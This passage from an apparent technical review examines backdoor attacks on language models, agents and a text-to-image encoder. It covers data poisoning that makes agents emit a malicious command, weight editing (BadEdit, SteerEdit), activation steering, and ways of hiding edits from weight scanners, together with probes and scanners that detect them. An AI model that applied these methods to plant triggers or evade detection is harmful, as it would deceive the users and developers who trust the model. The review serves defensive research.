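| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
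| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |

Most other success rates in the literature are best compared with the single-sample figures. In a single sample, the largest model produced the payload about half the time with the ordinary trigger and about one time in 55 with the rare one.

The two measures together show that success was uneven across prompts. In one run with the rare trigger, 3.96% of single responses contained the payload. If every prompt had that chance, about 73% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries, but only 20% did. The backdoor therefore worked repeatedly on a minority of prompts and hardly ever on the rest, so an attacker would gain little by retrying a prompt that resisted it.

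Hu and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained the payload command, whether or not the agent ran anything. They then had another language model judge whether a sample of those commands would work as written. It approved 98.5% of them for the ordinary trigger and 93.7% for the rare one.

#### How the backdoor fared at each stage

The backdoor was mostly invisible right after pre-training, when the model had not yet learned the conversation format. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-weight model scored 30.2% on the any-of-32 measure, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The rate rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the format, and was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tests for backdoors only before post-training could therefore miss one that emerges after clean training.

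Normal tests would not reveal it either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, against 58.3% for a clean model. They also did about as well as the clean model on command-line tasks.

#### The missing control for the ordinary trigger

The clean models never produced the payload, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of command-line requests after post-training. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. This is strong evidence that the rare string itself activates the payload.

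The evidence for the ordinary string is weaker. Its test prompts ask the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a natural way to do that. The rare-string prompts are unrelated tasks such as checking files, and Hu and colleagues had removed download and installation requests from them because such requests might act as a trigger on their own. They report no matching control in which the set-up requests name a different company, so part of the 92.7% could come from the kind of request rather than the path. The tests that produced 92.7% and 10.5% used different tasks as well as different triggers.

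### Poison rate and number of documents

If a corpus of T tokens contains n poisoned documents with an average length of t tokens, the poison rate p is

$$p = \frac{n\,t}{T}$$

In the main experiment, T is 100 billion for every model. Hu and colleagues' document counts imply that t is about 200, so a rate of 0.1% always means about 500,000 poisoned documents. Because the rate and the count were the same for every model, the rise from 13.1% to 92.7% is a difference between models and doesn't show whether the attack depends on rate or on count. Lowering the rate doesn't show this either, because with T fixed it lowers the count by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues also trained every size of model on the same number of tokens, so their results have the same limitation.

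To test whether an attack depends on the poisoned share of the training data or on the number of poisoned documents, researchers have to vary the amount of clean data while holding that number fixed. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for the best use of computing power, so larger models saw more clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the models output gibberish. The attack worked on every model when they used 250 poisoned documents and on none when they used 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

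The larger models in that comparison also had more training data, and because larger models learn more from each example, their size could have cancelled out the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-weight models on half and double the usual data. In Anthropic's charts of these runs, the backdoor appears after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the corpus. The charts also show that "near-constant" is approximate. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model's text became less garbled than the others', while with 500 the curves for all model sizes nearly coincide.

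In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued pre-training an existing 6.9-billion-weight model at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, using a payload that makes the model switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned examples into each batch (the group of examples used for a single update of the weights), the model needed more of them. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

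Their fine-tuning experiment is the cleanest because the model stays the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. However, the extra clean examples were harmless instructions. Each dataset had as many harmful requests paired with refusals as poisoned examples, so half of the harmful requests were always poisoned. This shows that unrelated data dilutes poison very little. Data that contradicts the hidden rule may dilute it more, as it did for the exact-length trigger in Wen and colleagues' work.

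#### Why 250 documents failed to plant an agentic backdoor

Hu and colleagues did vary the corpus in a few extra runs, giving larger models more data. Three runs with the rare trigger kept the number of poisoned documents at 50,000:

| Weights | Corpus | Poison rate | Any of 32 samples, after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
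| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results vary more than they would if the count alone decided the outcome, but they don't fall from top to bottom as they would if the rate alone did. They also conflict with the paper's statement that success rises with model size in every configuration. However, each row is a single run, and identical runs at 0.1% differed by a factor of five for the 4-billion-weight model, so these runs are too noisy to support either explanation.

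With 250 documents, the agentic attack failed in all five runs, across all three model sizes. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' findings, because their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, making 420,000 tokens in total, against about 50,000 here. Anthropic's related point about counting documents is that an attacker sure of getting one page into a corpus could make that page longer.

Length doesn't explain the whole difference, because Hu and colleagues' runs with 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens and the best of them reached only 1.4%. Their payload was also harder, since the model had to reproduce an exact command rather than just produce nonsense. It also had to survive post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Hu and colleagues cite the study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues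 call the question open. Their figure of 250 documents applies to a simple payload measured directly after pre-training. A fixed number of documents may also be enough for malicious commands, but that number would be much higher.

### When later training removes a backdoor

Later training does remove some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attacker poisons supervised fine-tuning examples meant to teach refusal. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%. The researchers then applied DPO with clean data. In all three model sizes they tested, answers to prompts with and without the trigger then had overlapping reward scores, so the trigger no longer made a noticeable difference.

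DPO had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' backdoor, although both studies used preference pairs from the same Anthropic collection of safety data. The difference in payloads probably explains this. Preference training on safety teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes it comply with them, but it has little bearing on which shell command an agent writes. If this is right, a developer should not expect general safety training to remove a payload that affects other kinds of behaviour.

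Clean training unrelated to the payload can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. With one mixture, the rate fell quickly at first but ended up higher than with another, where it had fallen slowly. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no general rule. Wen and colleagues' length-triggered backdoor also only partly survived.

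Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations to try to provoke the hidden behaviour directly, and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted version of this method removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested. This is some improvement on the adversarial training that failed in Sleeper Agents, which depended on finding the right prompts.

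### Catching the model as the payload begins

Anthropic's follow-up to Sleeper Agents tried to detect the backdoor from the model's internal activations. The method needs only two short texts. In one, an AI answers "yes" when asked whether it is helpful, and in the other it answers "no". The researchers record the model's activations at the last token of each text, at a layer near the middle, and subtract one from the other. With more than one pair, they subtract averages:

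$$u = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}, \qquad s(x) = u \cdot h(x)$$

Here h(x) is the list of activations at the end of prompt x. "True" marks the texts with the more worrying answer, and u is the direction that separates them from the others. The score s(x) measures how far a new prompt lies in that direction. A high score predicts, before the model writes anything, that it will misbehave.

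On the code-writing model, the method had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the payload had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The method also worked on the team's other backdoored models. On a clean Claude 2, with no backdoor to detect, it found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

The researchers were suspicious that such a simple method worked so well, so they tried 1,000 random directions. The best one reached 95.3%. Triggered and untriggered coding questions evidently differed so much inside the model that many directions could distinguish them. The researchers warn that this difference may be a side effect of how they planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

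A probe of this kind also can't show that a model is free of backdoors before anyone uses it. It detects a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it has to run on every input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, treats it as a safety filter, meant to flag danger rather than explain the mechanism.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found that knowing where a model detects its trigger isn't enough to disable the backdoor. It planted harmless language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output. Removing certain other features from the main stream of information passed between layers suppressed the payload.

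### Scanning open-weight models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that lets people who download a model look for a backdoor trigger before using it. The scanner needs the model's weights, but it does no training and needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

Microsoft (2026) describes the signs that the scanner looks for. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When a tester gives such a model only the markers that normally open a conversation, it often writes out pieces of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious fragments of this text, puts each one into prompts and checks for two effects. If a fragment is a real trigger, the model's attention should focus on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output should become much less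 random because the payload replaces the many answers the model could have given.

"Fuzzy" triggers make the search easier. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could draw harmful answers from backdoored models. But when Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with triggers that looked similar to the real one, the models mostly behaved normally.

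*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models whose payload was a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms even if it wrongly flagged one clean model in five. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies.

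Microsoft says the method works best on fixed responses. Other scanner tests have also focused on this easy case. Reese and colleagues describe a test of BAIT on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, in which every trigger and payload was a random sentence.

The first step of Microsoft's scanner, getting the model to leak its training data, is harder when the trigger is closer to a topic than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model with no prompt to see whether the poisoned data would leak. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor. They did not test the rest of the scanner, but its later steps depend on the leaked text.

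*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for backdoors without running the model. It calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and ranks every token in the vocabulary by it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. An attacker who knew which weights the scanner reads cut its success to 0 of 16 by keeping the backdoor out of those weights and disguising the gap. In eight of these models the disguise was random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

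Hu and colleagues don't report testing a scanner on their poisoned agents. The fixed command should suit Microsoft's method. The ordinary trigger may not, because it is a family of file paths, and the poison is a thousandth of a large corpus in which each document is different. They recommend checking what the agent does instead. A developer can run it in an isolated environment, give it few permissions and require human approval for risky commands. Hu and colleagues didn't test these measures, which don't depend on finding the trigger because the agent has to issue the command before it can do any harm.

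## Editing a language model's weights or activations

An attacker who has a copy of the finished model can insert a backdoor without a poisoned corpus or a training run. BadEdit calculates a change to a few weights and writes it into the model. The Trojan Activation Attack (TA²) leaves the weights alone and alters the activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs.

### Feed-forward layers as a memory

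*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats planting a backdoor as a form of fact editing. The attacker downloads an open model, edits it and uploads the edited version for others to use. (A different Li and colleagues built the BackdoorLLM benchmark.)

Every layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part passes each token through two weight matrices, and researchers who edit facts treat it as a memory. The first matrix helps produce a list of numbers called a key, which might represent "the capital of France". The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to give another list, the value, which makes "Paris" a likely next word. To change the fact, researchers edit W so that the same key gives a different value. This picture of how models store knowledge is simplified, but it is accurate enough for many edits to work.

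In a backdoor, the key comes from the trigger and the value leads to the payload. One key isn't enough, because attention mixes the surrounding words into the trigger's representation and so gives it a slightly different key in every sentence. BadEdit therefore puts the trigger into 15 sample texts and takes a key from each. For each key, it searches for a value that makes the attacker's output as likely as possible. It then looks for the change Δ to W that minimises

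$$\lVert \Delta K \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_b - V_b \rVert^2$$

K contains the keys that ordinary text produces, K_b contains the trigger's keys, and V_b contains the values the attacker wants them to return. The first term penalises any change in what ordinary keys return, and the second penalises trigger keys that still return the wrong value. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the best Δ directly. BadEdit also makes a similar edit for clean versions of the samples, to keep their answers correct.

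A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show how this works. Suppose that ordinary text always produces the key (1, 0), the trigger produces (0, 1), and W returns each key unchanged. The attacker wants the trigger to return (3, 1) instead. The solution is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

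The edited matrix still returns (1, 0) for the ordinary key but now returns (3, 1) for the trigger. Both terms are zero, so the backdoor has no side effects.

Suppose an ordinary word also produces the key (0, 1), but its proper value is (0, 1). No matrix can give the same key two values. The best compromise replaces the 3 in Δ with 1.5, so both the trigger and the ordinary word return (1.5, 1). This weakens the payload and changes the model's normal behaviour.

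Real keys have thousands of numbers, so a rare word can have a direction largely to itself, while a common word shares its direction with other words. BadEdit's results fit this explanation. With the edit applied in fewer, larger batches, two common words used as triggers succeeded 5.66% and 0% of the time on a sentiment task, while every rarer trigger succeeded more than 94% of the time. Smaller batches raised the common words' success rates to 87.28% and 92.31%.

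### Speed, side effects and persistence

The edit took about two minutes on GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and changed 2% of the weights. The model then gave the attacker's label to every triggered sentence. Its accuracy on clean sentences, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was 86.08%, compared with 86.12% before the edit. Fine-tuning the model on the same 15 samples gave an attack success rate of 73.65% and cut that accuracy to 52.64%.

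BadEdit tested only one defence on the edited models, fine-tuning on clean data. Even after the models were fine-tuned on the full clean training set for the task, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on GPT2-XL and 89.34% of the time on the 6-billion-weight GPT-J. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoors from ordinary poisoning, but those attacks had also used only 15 samples, and several of their backdoors were weak to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that an edited backdoor outlasts one from a poisoning attack with plenty of samples.

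*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, correctly reports that BadEdit worked on models from GPT2-XL to LLaMA-2-13B and remained robust after fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuning results come from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, not LLaMA-2-13B.

The edit also tied the trigger more to a particular word than to the idea of a bad review. When the test prompts used "Bad" instead of "Negative" as the negative label, the success rate on GPT2-XL fell from 100% to 61.49%.

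*MEGen* (2024) extends the approach to longer outputs, so the backdoor can alter generated text as well as labels. It adapts the trigger to the task and its instructions to fit the surrounding prompt, then edits the model with a small batch of poisoned data.

### Whether larger models resist editing

BackdoorLLM repeated BadEdit on newer models and got much weaker results. The table gives the ASR on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences with two labels, so chance is about 50%. "Zero-shot" prompts contain only the question, and "few-shot" prompts add worked examples.

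| Model | Zero-shot, with trigger | Zero-shot, without | Few-shot, with trigger | Few-shot, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) | 99.54% | 58.94% | 98.59% | 49.65% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 88.57% | 50.96% | 65.46% | 56.85% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 60.69% | 48.07% | 71.12% | 48.02% |

The trigger adds only about 13 points on LLaMA-3-8B with zero-shot prompts. BackdoorLLM concludes that larger, instruction-tuned models are harder to edit, and suggests that this is because they have more redundant weights, which make it difficult to find the right ones to change.

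The comparison can't support a conclusion about model size, because GPT-2 is a 2019 base model, while LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct is a 2024 chat model with a newer architecture and far more training. The largest zero-shot drop, from 88.57% to 60.69%, is between two models of almost the same size. With few-shot prompts, the order reverses, and the attack does better on LLaMA-3-8B than on LLaMA-2-7B.

Architecture alone doesn't explain the pattern either. TinyLLaMA, which has 1.1 billion weights and closely follows LLaMA-2's design, gave the attacker's label on 98.19% of triggered inputs.

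The original paper also contains contrary results. BackdoorLLM describes the BadEdit study as conducted on GPT-2, but BadEdit's appendix includes LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On SST-2, the attack succeeded 97.55% of the time on the smaller model and 98.69% on the larger. Of the other three tasks, the attack's success rate was higher on the larger model in one and slightly lower in two. These appear to be base models, so instruction tuning could explain some of the gap between 97.55% and the benchmark's 88.57%.

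The choice of layers could also explain part of it. On GPT2-XL, edits to the first ten or last five layers worked much less well than edits to the middle layers, and BadEdit used different layers for each model. The benchmark kept the original settings, but BadEdit had none for LLaMA-3, which came out later.

Some evidence suggests that model size affects how well these edits work. With 5 to 11 samples, BadEdit reports much higher success on the 1.5-billion-weight GPT2-XL than on LLaMA-2-13B, but with 15 samples, success was high on both. The paper infers that larger models need more samples, though even this comparison mixes two model families. A proper test would edit several sizes of one family, all base models or all chat models, and choose the best layers for each.

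### Steering a model while it runs

Wang and Shu (2023), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations instead. They run the same prompts through the chat model they want to attack and through a "teacher", usually a version of the model without safety training. At one layer, they subtract the teacher's activations from the chat model's and average the differences over all n prompts:

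$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{chat}} - a_i^{\text{teacher}}\right), \qquad x' = x + c\,z$$

The result, z, is a steering vector. While the model runs, the attacker adds c times z to the activations x at that layer, and the model continues from the altered activations x′. Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents uses a similar subtraction, but only to measure activations.

The number c is the intervention strength. Because z points from the teacher towards the well-behaved model, a negative c pushes the model towards the teacher's behaviour. If c is too close to zero, the answers hardly change, and if it is too far from zero, the text becomes incoherent. Wang and Shu pick the layer where the two models' activations differ most, then try a range of strengths and keep the one that best balances fluency with the attacker's aim.

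Steering reduced refusals of harmful requests from 75.58% to 48.27% in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and from 81.92% to 1.73% in Vicuna-7B, another chat model. These drops overstate the harm, since Wang and Shu found that the steered models' answers could be of little practical use. For example, one request for code to write spam emails got a poor result.

BackdoorLLM also repeated this attack. On LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, with free-form requests, the steered model complied with 25.38% of harmful requests, compared with 28.27% without steering. These percentages correspond to 132 and 147 of 520 requests, so the small drop may be chance, but the attack clearly failed. BackdoorLLM reports using 400 requests to build the attack and reserving 120 for testing. But the results match fractions of 520, so the test probably included the requests used to build the steering vector, which would normally help the attacker.

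The benchmark concludes from this failure that the attack doesn't work on more capable models. It contrasts the 25.38% with 67.50% on LLaMA-2-7B and 71.92% on Vicuna-7B, but those two figures come from multiple-choice prompts, in which the model picks between a clean answer and a harmful one. LLaMA-2-13B scored 98.46% on multiple-choice prompts, the highest jailbreaking result in the table, so prompt format mattered more than model size here. Picking a harmful option is easier than writing a harmful answer, so the free-form result better indicates what an attacker could achieve.

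Wang and Shu tested the effect of model size within one model family and found no clear effect. With free-form prompts, steering reduced the share of truthful and informative answers by 10.16 percentage points on LLaMA-2-7B, 11.03 on LLaMA-2-13B and 9.98 on LLaMA-2-70B. LLaMA-2-70B is the largest model in any of these experiments, but the test covered only truthfulness, not jailbreaking.

### An attack without a trigger

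TA² needs no trigger in the input, so it doesn't fit the usual definition of a backdoor. Wang and Shu say that arbitrary prompts set off their attack. BackdoorLLM lists the steering vector itself as the trigger, so the attack success rate it reports "with the trigger" is the rate with the vector added. The person running the model supplies that vector, and every user then gets the altered behaviour.

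The attacker must also control the software that runs the model. With that control, they could replace the model, rewrite its answers or add hidden instructions to every prompt, so steering gives them little extra power. Steering is more useful as an efficient way to change a model that they plan to offer to others, which is how Wang and Shu present it.

The operator could create a trigger by writing code that adds the vector only when a prompt contains a certain word. The whole system would then behave like a backdoored model, but the hidden rule would be in ordinary code, where a reviewer could read it. Wang and Shu propose two countermeasures but tested neither. One is to check that a deployed model has no extra files, and the other is to design models so that an added vector produces nonsense.

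Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, also consider plain steering unsuitable as a backdoor, because it usually affects all inputs and requires a change to the running system. For example, when they removed the internal direction associated with refusals from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct for every input, the model complied with 85.8% of harmful requests with a trigger word and 82.0% without it. TA² as published is better described as tampering with a deployed model than as a backdoor.

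### Building the steering into the weights

Yin and colleagues then turned steering into a backdoor that works through the weights alone. Their method, SteerEdit, addresses a weakness in earlier editing attacks on safety training. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025) introduced JailbreakEdit, which edits a model so that a trigger makes it begin its answer by agreeing. The model can still go on to refuse or give harmless advice. *DualEdit* (2025) is designed to reduce this "safety fallback" by regulating both agreement and refusal.

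SteerEdit first finds the direction that separates the model's activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. It then edits W so that the trigger's key adds this direction to the output. BadEdit only penalises Δ's effect on ordinary keys, while SteerEdit requires Δ to have almost no effect on a large sample of them. In the two-dimensional example, only the second column of W can change, because the ordinary key never uses it. This restriction is needed to hide the backdoor, since removing it raised compliance with untriggered harmful requests from 2.3% to 63.7%.

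The table gives results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a guide for judging whether the answers are actually useful. The last three columns give the ASR with the trigger under each defence.

| Attack | With trigger | Without trigger | ONION | BEAT | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 1.0% | 1.4% | – | – | – |
| JailbreakEdit | 26.7% | 2.1% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
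| DualEdit | 37.2% | 2.4% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| SteerEdit | 53.5% | 2.3% | 14.5% | 10.6% | 13.9% |

An 8-billion-weight chat model can therefore be backdoored by editing, even though BadEdit barely worked on the same model in the benchmark. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the payloads differ, but a model's resistance to one editing method is weak evidence that it will resist others.

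Editing didn't always beat poisoned fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning succeeded on 51.6% of triggered requests and SteerEdit on 45.7%. But SteerEdit did less damage to the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning cut LLaMA-3-8B's score on a maths test from 74.6% to 48.8%, while JailbreakEdit reduced it to 64.6% and SteerEdit to 74.0%.

All three defences work on the prompt. ONION deletes improbable words, BEAT screens inputs for signs of a backdoor, and Self-Reminder adds a note telling the model to behave responsibly. They stopped most of the attacks, but SteerEdit's success rate was still at least ten times the untouched model's 1.0%. Self-Reminder also made models refuse harmless requests more often. With JailbreakEdit, the refusal rate on these requests rose from 22.8% to 40.0%. The trigger was a rare token, which ONION is good at finding. Yin and colleagues say that more natural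 triggers and defences designed for this kind of attack still need testing.

None of these defences examines the weights. BadEdit changes only two or three layers, so comparing the edited model with the original could in principle find the edit. Microsoft recommends this comparison as a defence against Lazarus.

### Spare capacity and automated editing

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the paper on Lazarus, describes how to plant backdoors in AI agents by reprogramming dormant neurons. The basic version finds the new weights by solving linear equations, without poisoned pre-training data or gradient-based fine-tuning. The paper also describes BadMoE, a 2025 attack on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised modules. BadMoE hides the backdoor in rarely used modules, then changes the routing so that inputs containing the trigger go to them.

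Both attacks use parts of the model that mostly go unused on ordinary inputs. This complicates the benchmark's explanation of why large models might be harder to edit. Redundant weights may make it harder to find where a model stores an association, but they also give an attacker more places to put a new one.

In late 2026, researchers began testing whether a language model could do the editing itself. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek Flash a plain-language description of a backdoor and access to another model's weights, but no editing formula and no hint about which layers to change. Over 18 sessions, the edited models produced the payload on an average of 99.2% of reviews containing the trigger when the reviews were of the kind used for editing, and 97.6% when they came from a different site. Scores on general tests stayed within 1.7 points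 of the original models' scores. The edited models were small, with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, and labelling reviews is among the easiest behaviours to corrupt.

*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tests the same ability under similar restrictions. The editing model sees the weights and an instruction, but it can't run the target model, calculate gradients or learn how its edits performed. The study tests behaviour only when the edited weights load, so an attack success rate measured this way leaves out edits that break the model altogether, which an attacker could discard before trying again.

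## Backdoors in the text encoder of an image generator

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, were the first to put a backdoor in an image generator by altering only its text encoder. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of models that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Many other systems also use CLIP.

The attacker in the study downloads the clean encoder, adds a backdoor and distributes the result, for instance from a web address that resembles a trusted one. The attacker needs a collection of English text, but not access to CLIP's training data or knowledge of the victim's system. Developers usually use a text encoder without training it further, so the backdoor rarely has to survive later training.

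Most triggers in the study were homoglyphs, letters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin ones. A reader can't see that the "o" in "boat" is Cyrillic, but the encoder receives a different character. Emoji and ordinary words also worked as triggers.

The study has two kinds of payload. In one, a hidden prompt replaces the user's, so a request for a boat on a lake produces a picture of the singer Rick Astley. In the other, the picture keeps its subject but gains an attribute, such as being black and white.

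### Training a student against a frozen teacher

Struppek and colleagues start with two identical copies of the encoder, which turns a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. They freeze one copy, the teacher, and train the other, the student, which becomes the poisoned encoder. The student is trained to produce the same embedding as the teacher unless the prompt contains the trigger, in which case it should produce the teacher's embedding of the hidden prompt.

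Training the student encoder requires no images. The denoiser can already generate images from the teacher's embeddings, so if the student outputs the hidden prompt's embedding, the denoiser will generate the hidden image.

To compare two embeddings a and b, the method uses their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

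The two losses are then

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X}\cos\big(E(y),\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big),\qquad L_{\text{clean}}=-\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}\cos\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big)$$

E is the teacher and Ẽ is the student. X and X′ are batches of ordinary prompts, v ⊕ t is a prompt with the trigger inserted, and y is the hidden prompt. For an attribute backdoor, y is the user's prompt with the attribute written into it. The minus signs make each loss fall as the embeddings become more similar. Training minimises L_clean + λL_backdoor, the same sum that BackdoorLLM uses for language models.

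Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of hundreds. The teacher encodes "a boat on a lake" as (1, 0) and the hidden prompt as (0, 1). Before training, the student encodes the boat prompt as (1, 0) with or without the trigger. The cosine is 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the triggered one, so with λ = 0.2 the total loss is −1.

After some training, the student gives (0.6, 0.8) for the triggered prompt and (0.96, 0.28) for the clean one. The cosines are now 0.8 and 0.96, so the loss has fallen to −0.96 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −1.12. If the clean embedding had instead moved to (0.8, 0.6), the loss would be −0.8 − 0.16 = −0.96, which is higher than at the start.

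In the real encoder, the two aims conflicted very little, and results hardly changed over a twenty-fold range of λ. The expected trade-off appeared far outside that range. The encoder's accuracy on an image-labelling test fell to 8.75% when λ was ten times the highest value in the range, and the triggered pictures barely resembled the hidden prompt when λ was a fiftieth of the lowest value.

### What the tests found

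Struppek and colleagues report no ASR because they think success in a generated picture is too qualitative to express as a rate. They used a separate, clean CLIP model to score how well each triggered picture matched the hidden prompt. They also calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real photographs, so a lower FID is better. The table gives averages for encoders with one whole-prompt backdoor.

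| Measure | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between triggered prompts and hidden prompt | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Match between picture and hidden prompt | 30.31 (hidden prompt typed in directly) | 30.79 (trigger only) |
| Cosine between clean prompts and teacher | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| FID on clean prompts | 17.05 | 17.54 |
| Accuracy on image labelling | 69.82% | 69.24% |

The second row is the best evidence that the attack works, because a single trigger character produced pictures that matched the hidden prompt about as well as if the user had typed it. When the researchers trained without the backdoor loss, the score was 15.69. The poisoned encoder's slight lead over the clean one is not meaningful, because the clean score covers 35 hidden prompts and the poisoned score only five.

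Inserting a backdoor took about 100 seconds on one graphics processor. The researchers also put 32 backdoors into a single encoder, each with its own trigger. The whole-prompt backdoors became somewhat weaker, but the sample pictures still showed the hidden content. The researchers put this encoder, unchanged, into an image search engine and ran the same query with each of the 32 trigger characters in turn. Each search returned pictures close to the corresponding hidden prompt.

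Some triggered images kept traces of the original prompt, and removing those traces could require replacing more than one letter. Attribute backdoors sometimes failed to change a celebrity's appearance.

The method can also be used for protection. Struppek and colleagues turned words associated with nudity into triggers with an empty target, which suppressed explicit pictures for prompts containing those words. A prompt about taking a shower could still produce explicit pictures.

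### Damage to prompts without a trigger

A poisoned encoder can produce visible errors without the trigger, even though the small changes in FID and labelling accuracy suggest that users would notice nothing. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) reproduced the attribute attack with black-and-white photography as the payload. When they then asked for black-and-white pictures in plain words, with no trigger, some of the pictures came out in colour.

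The test used 120 prompts that asked for the style and 120 matched prompts that didn't. On average, the poisoned encoder moved the first group's embeddings 9.43 times as far from their clean positions as the second group's. The match between picture and prompt also fell by as much as a third for the first group.

Chen and Zhu attribute this to the two training losses. One pulls many triggered prompts towards the target's embedding while the other holds clean prompts in place, and together they distort the region around the target. General tests don't detect the damage because few of their captions ask for the target style. The clean loss is an average over general text, so it probably doesn't detect the damage either.

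A backdoor that made the encoder treat its trigger as "dog" did much less harm. Prompts about dogs moved 1.50 times as far as unrelated ones, but their pictures matched no worse on average. Chen and Zhu's figures give little support to their description of severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts. Among the worst 5%, the match score fell by at least 0.0261 for dog prompts and 0.0229 for unrelated ones, and among the worst 1%, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

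A tester could look for this side effect, although they would have to guess which style to try. It also means that disabling the trigger may not repair the encoder. Chen and Zhu propose realigning the damaged encoder with a clean one, but anyone who has a clean copy could install that instead.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and its three encoders

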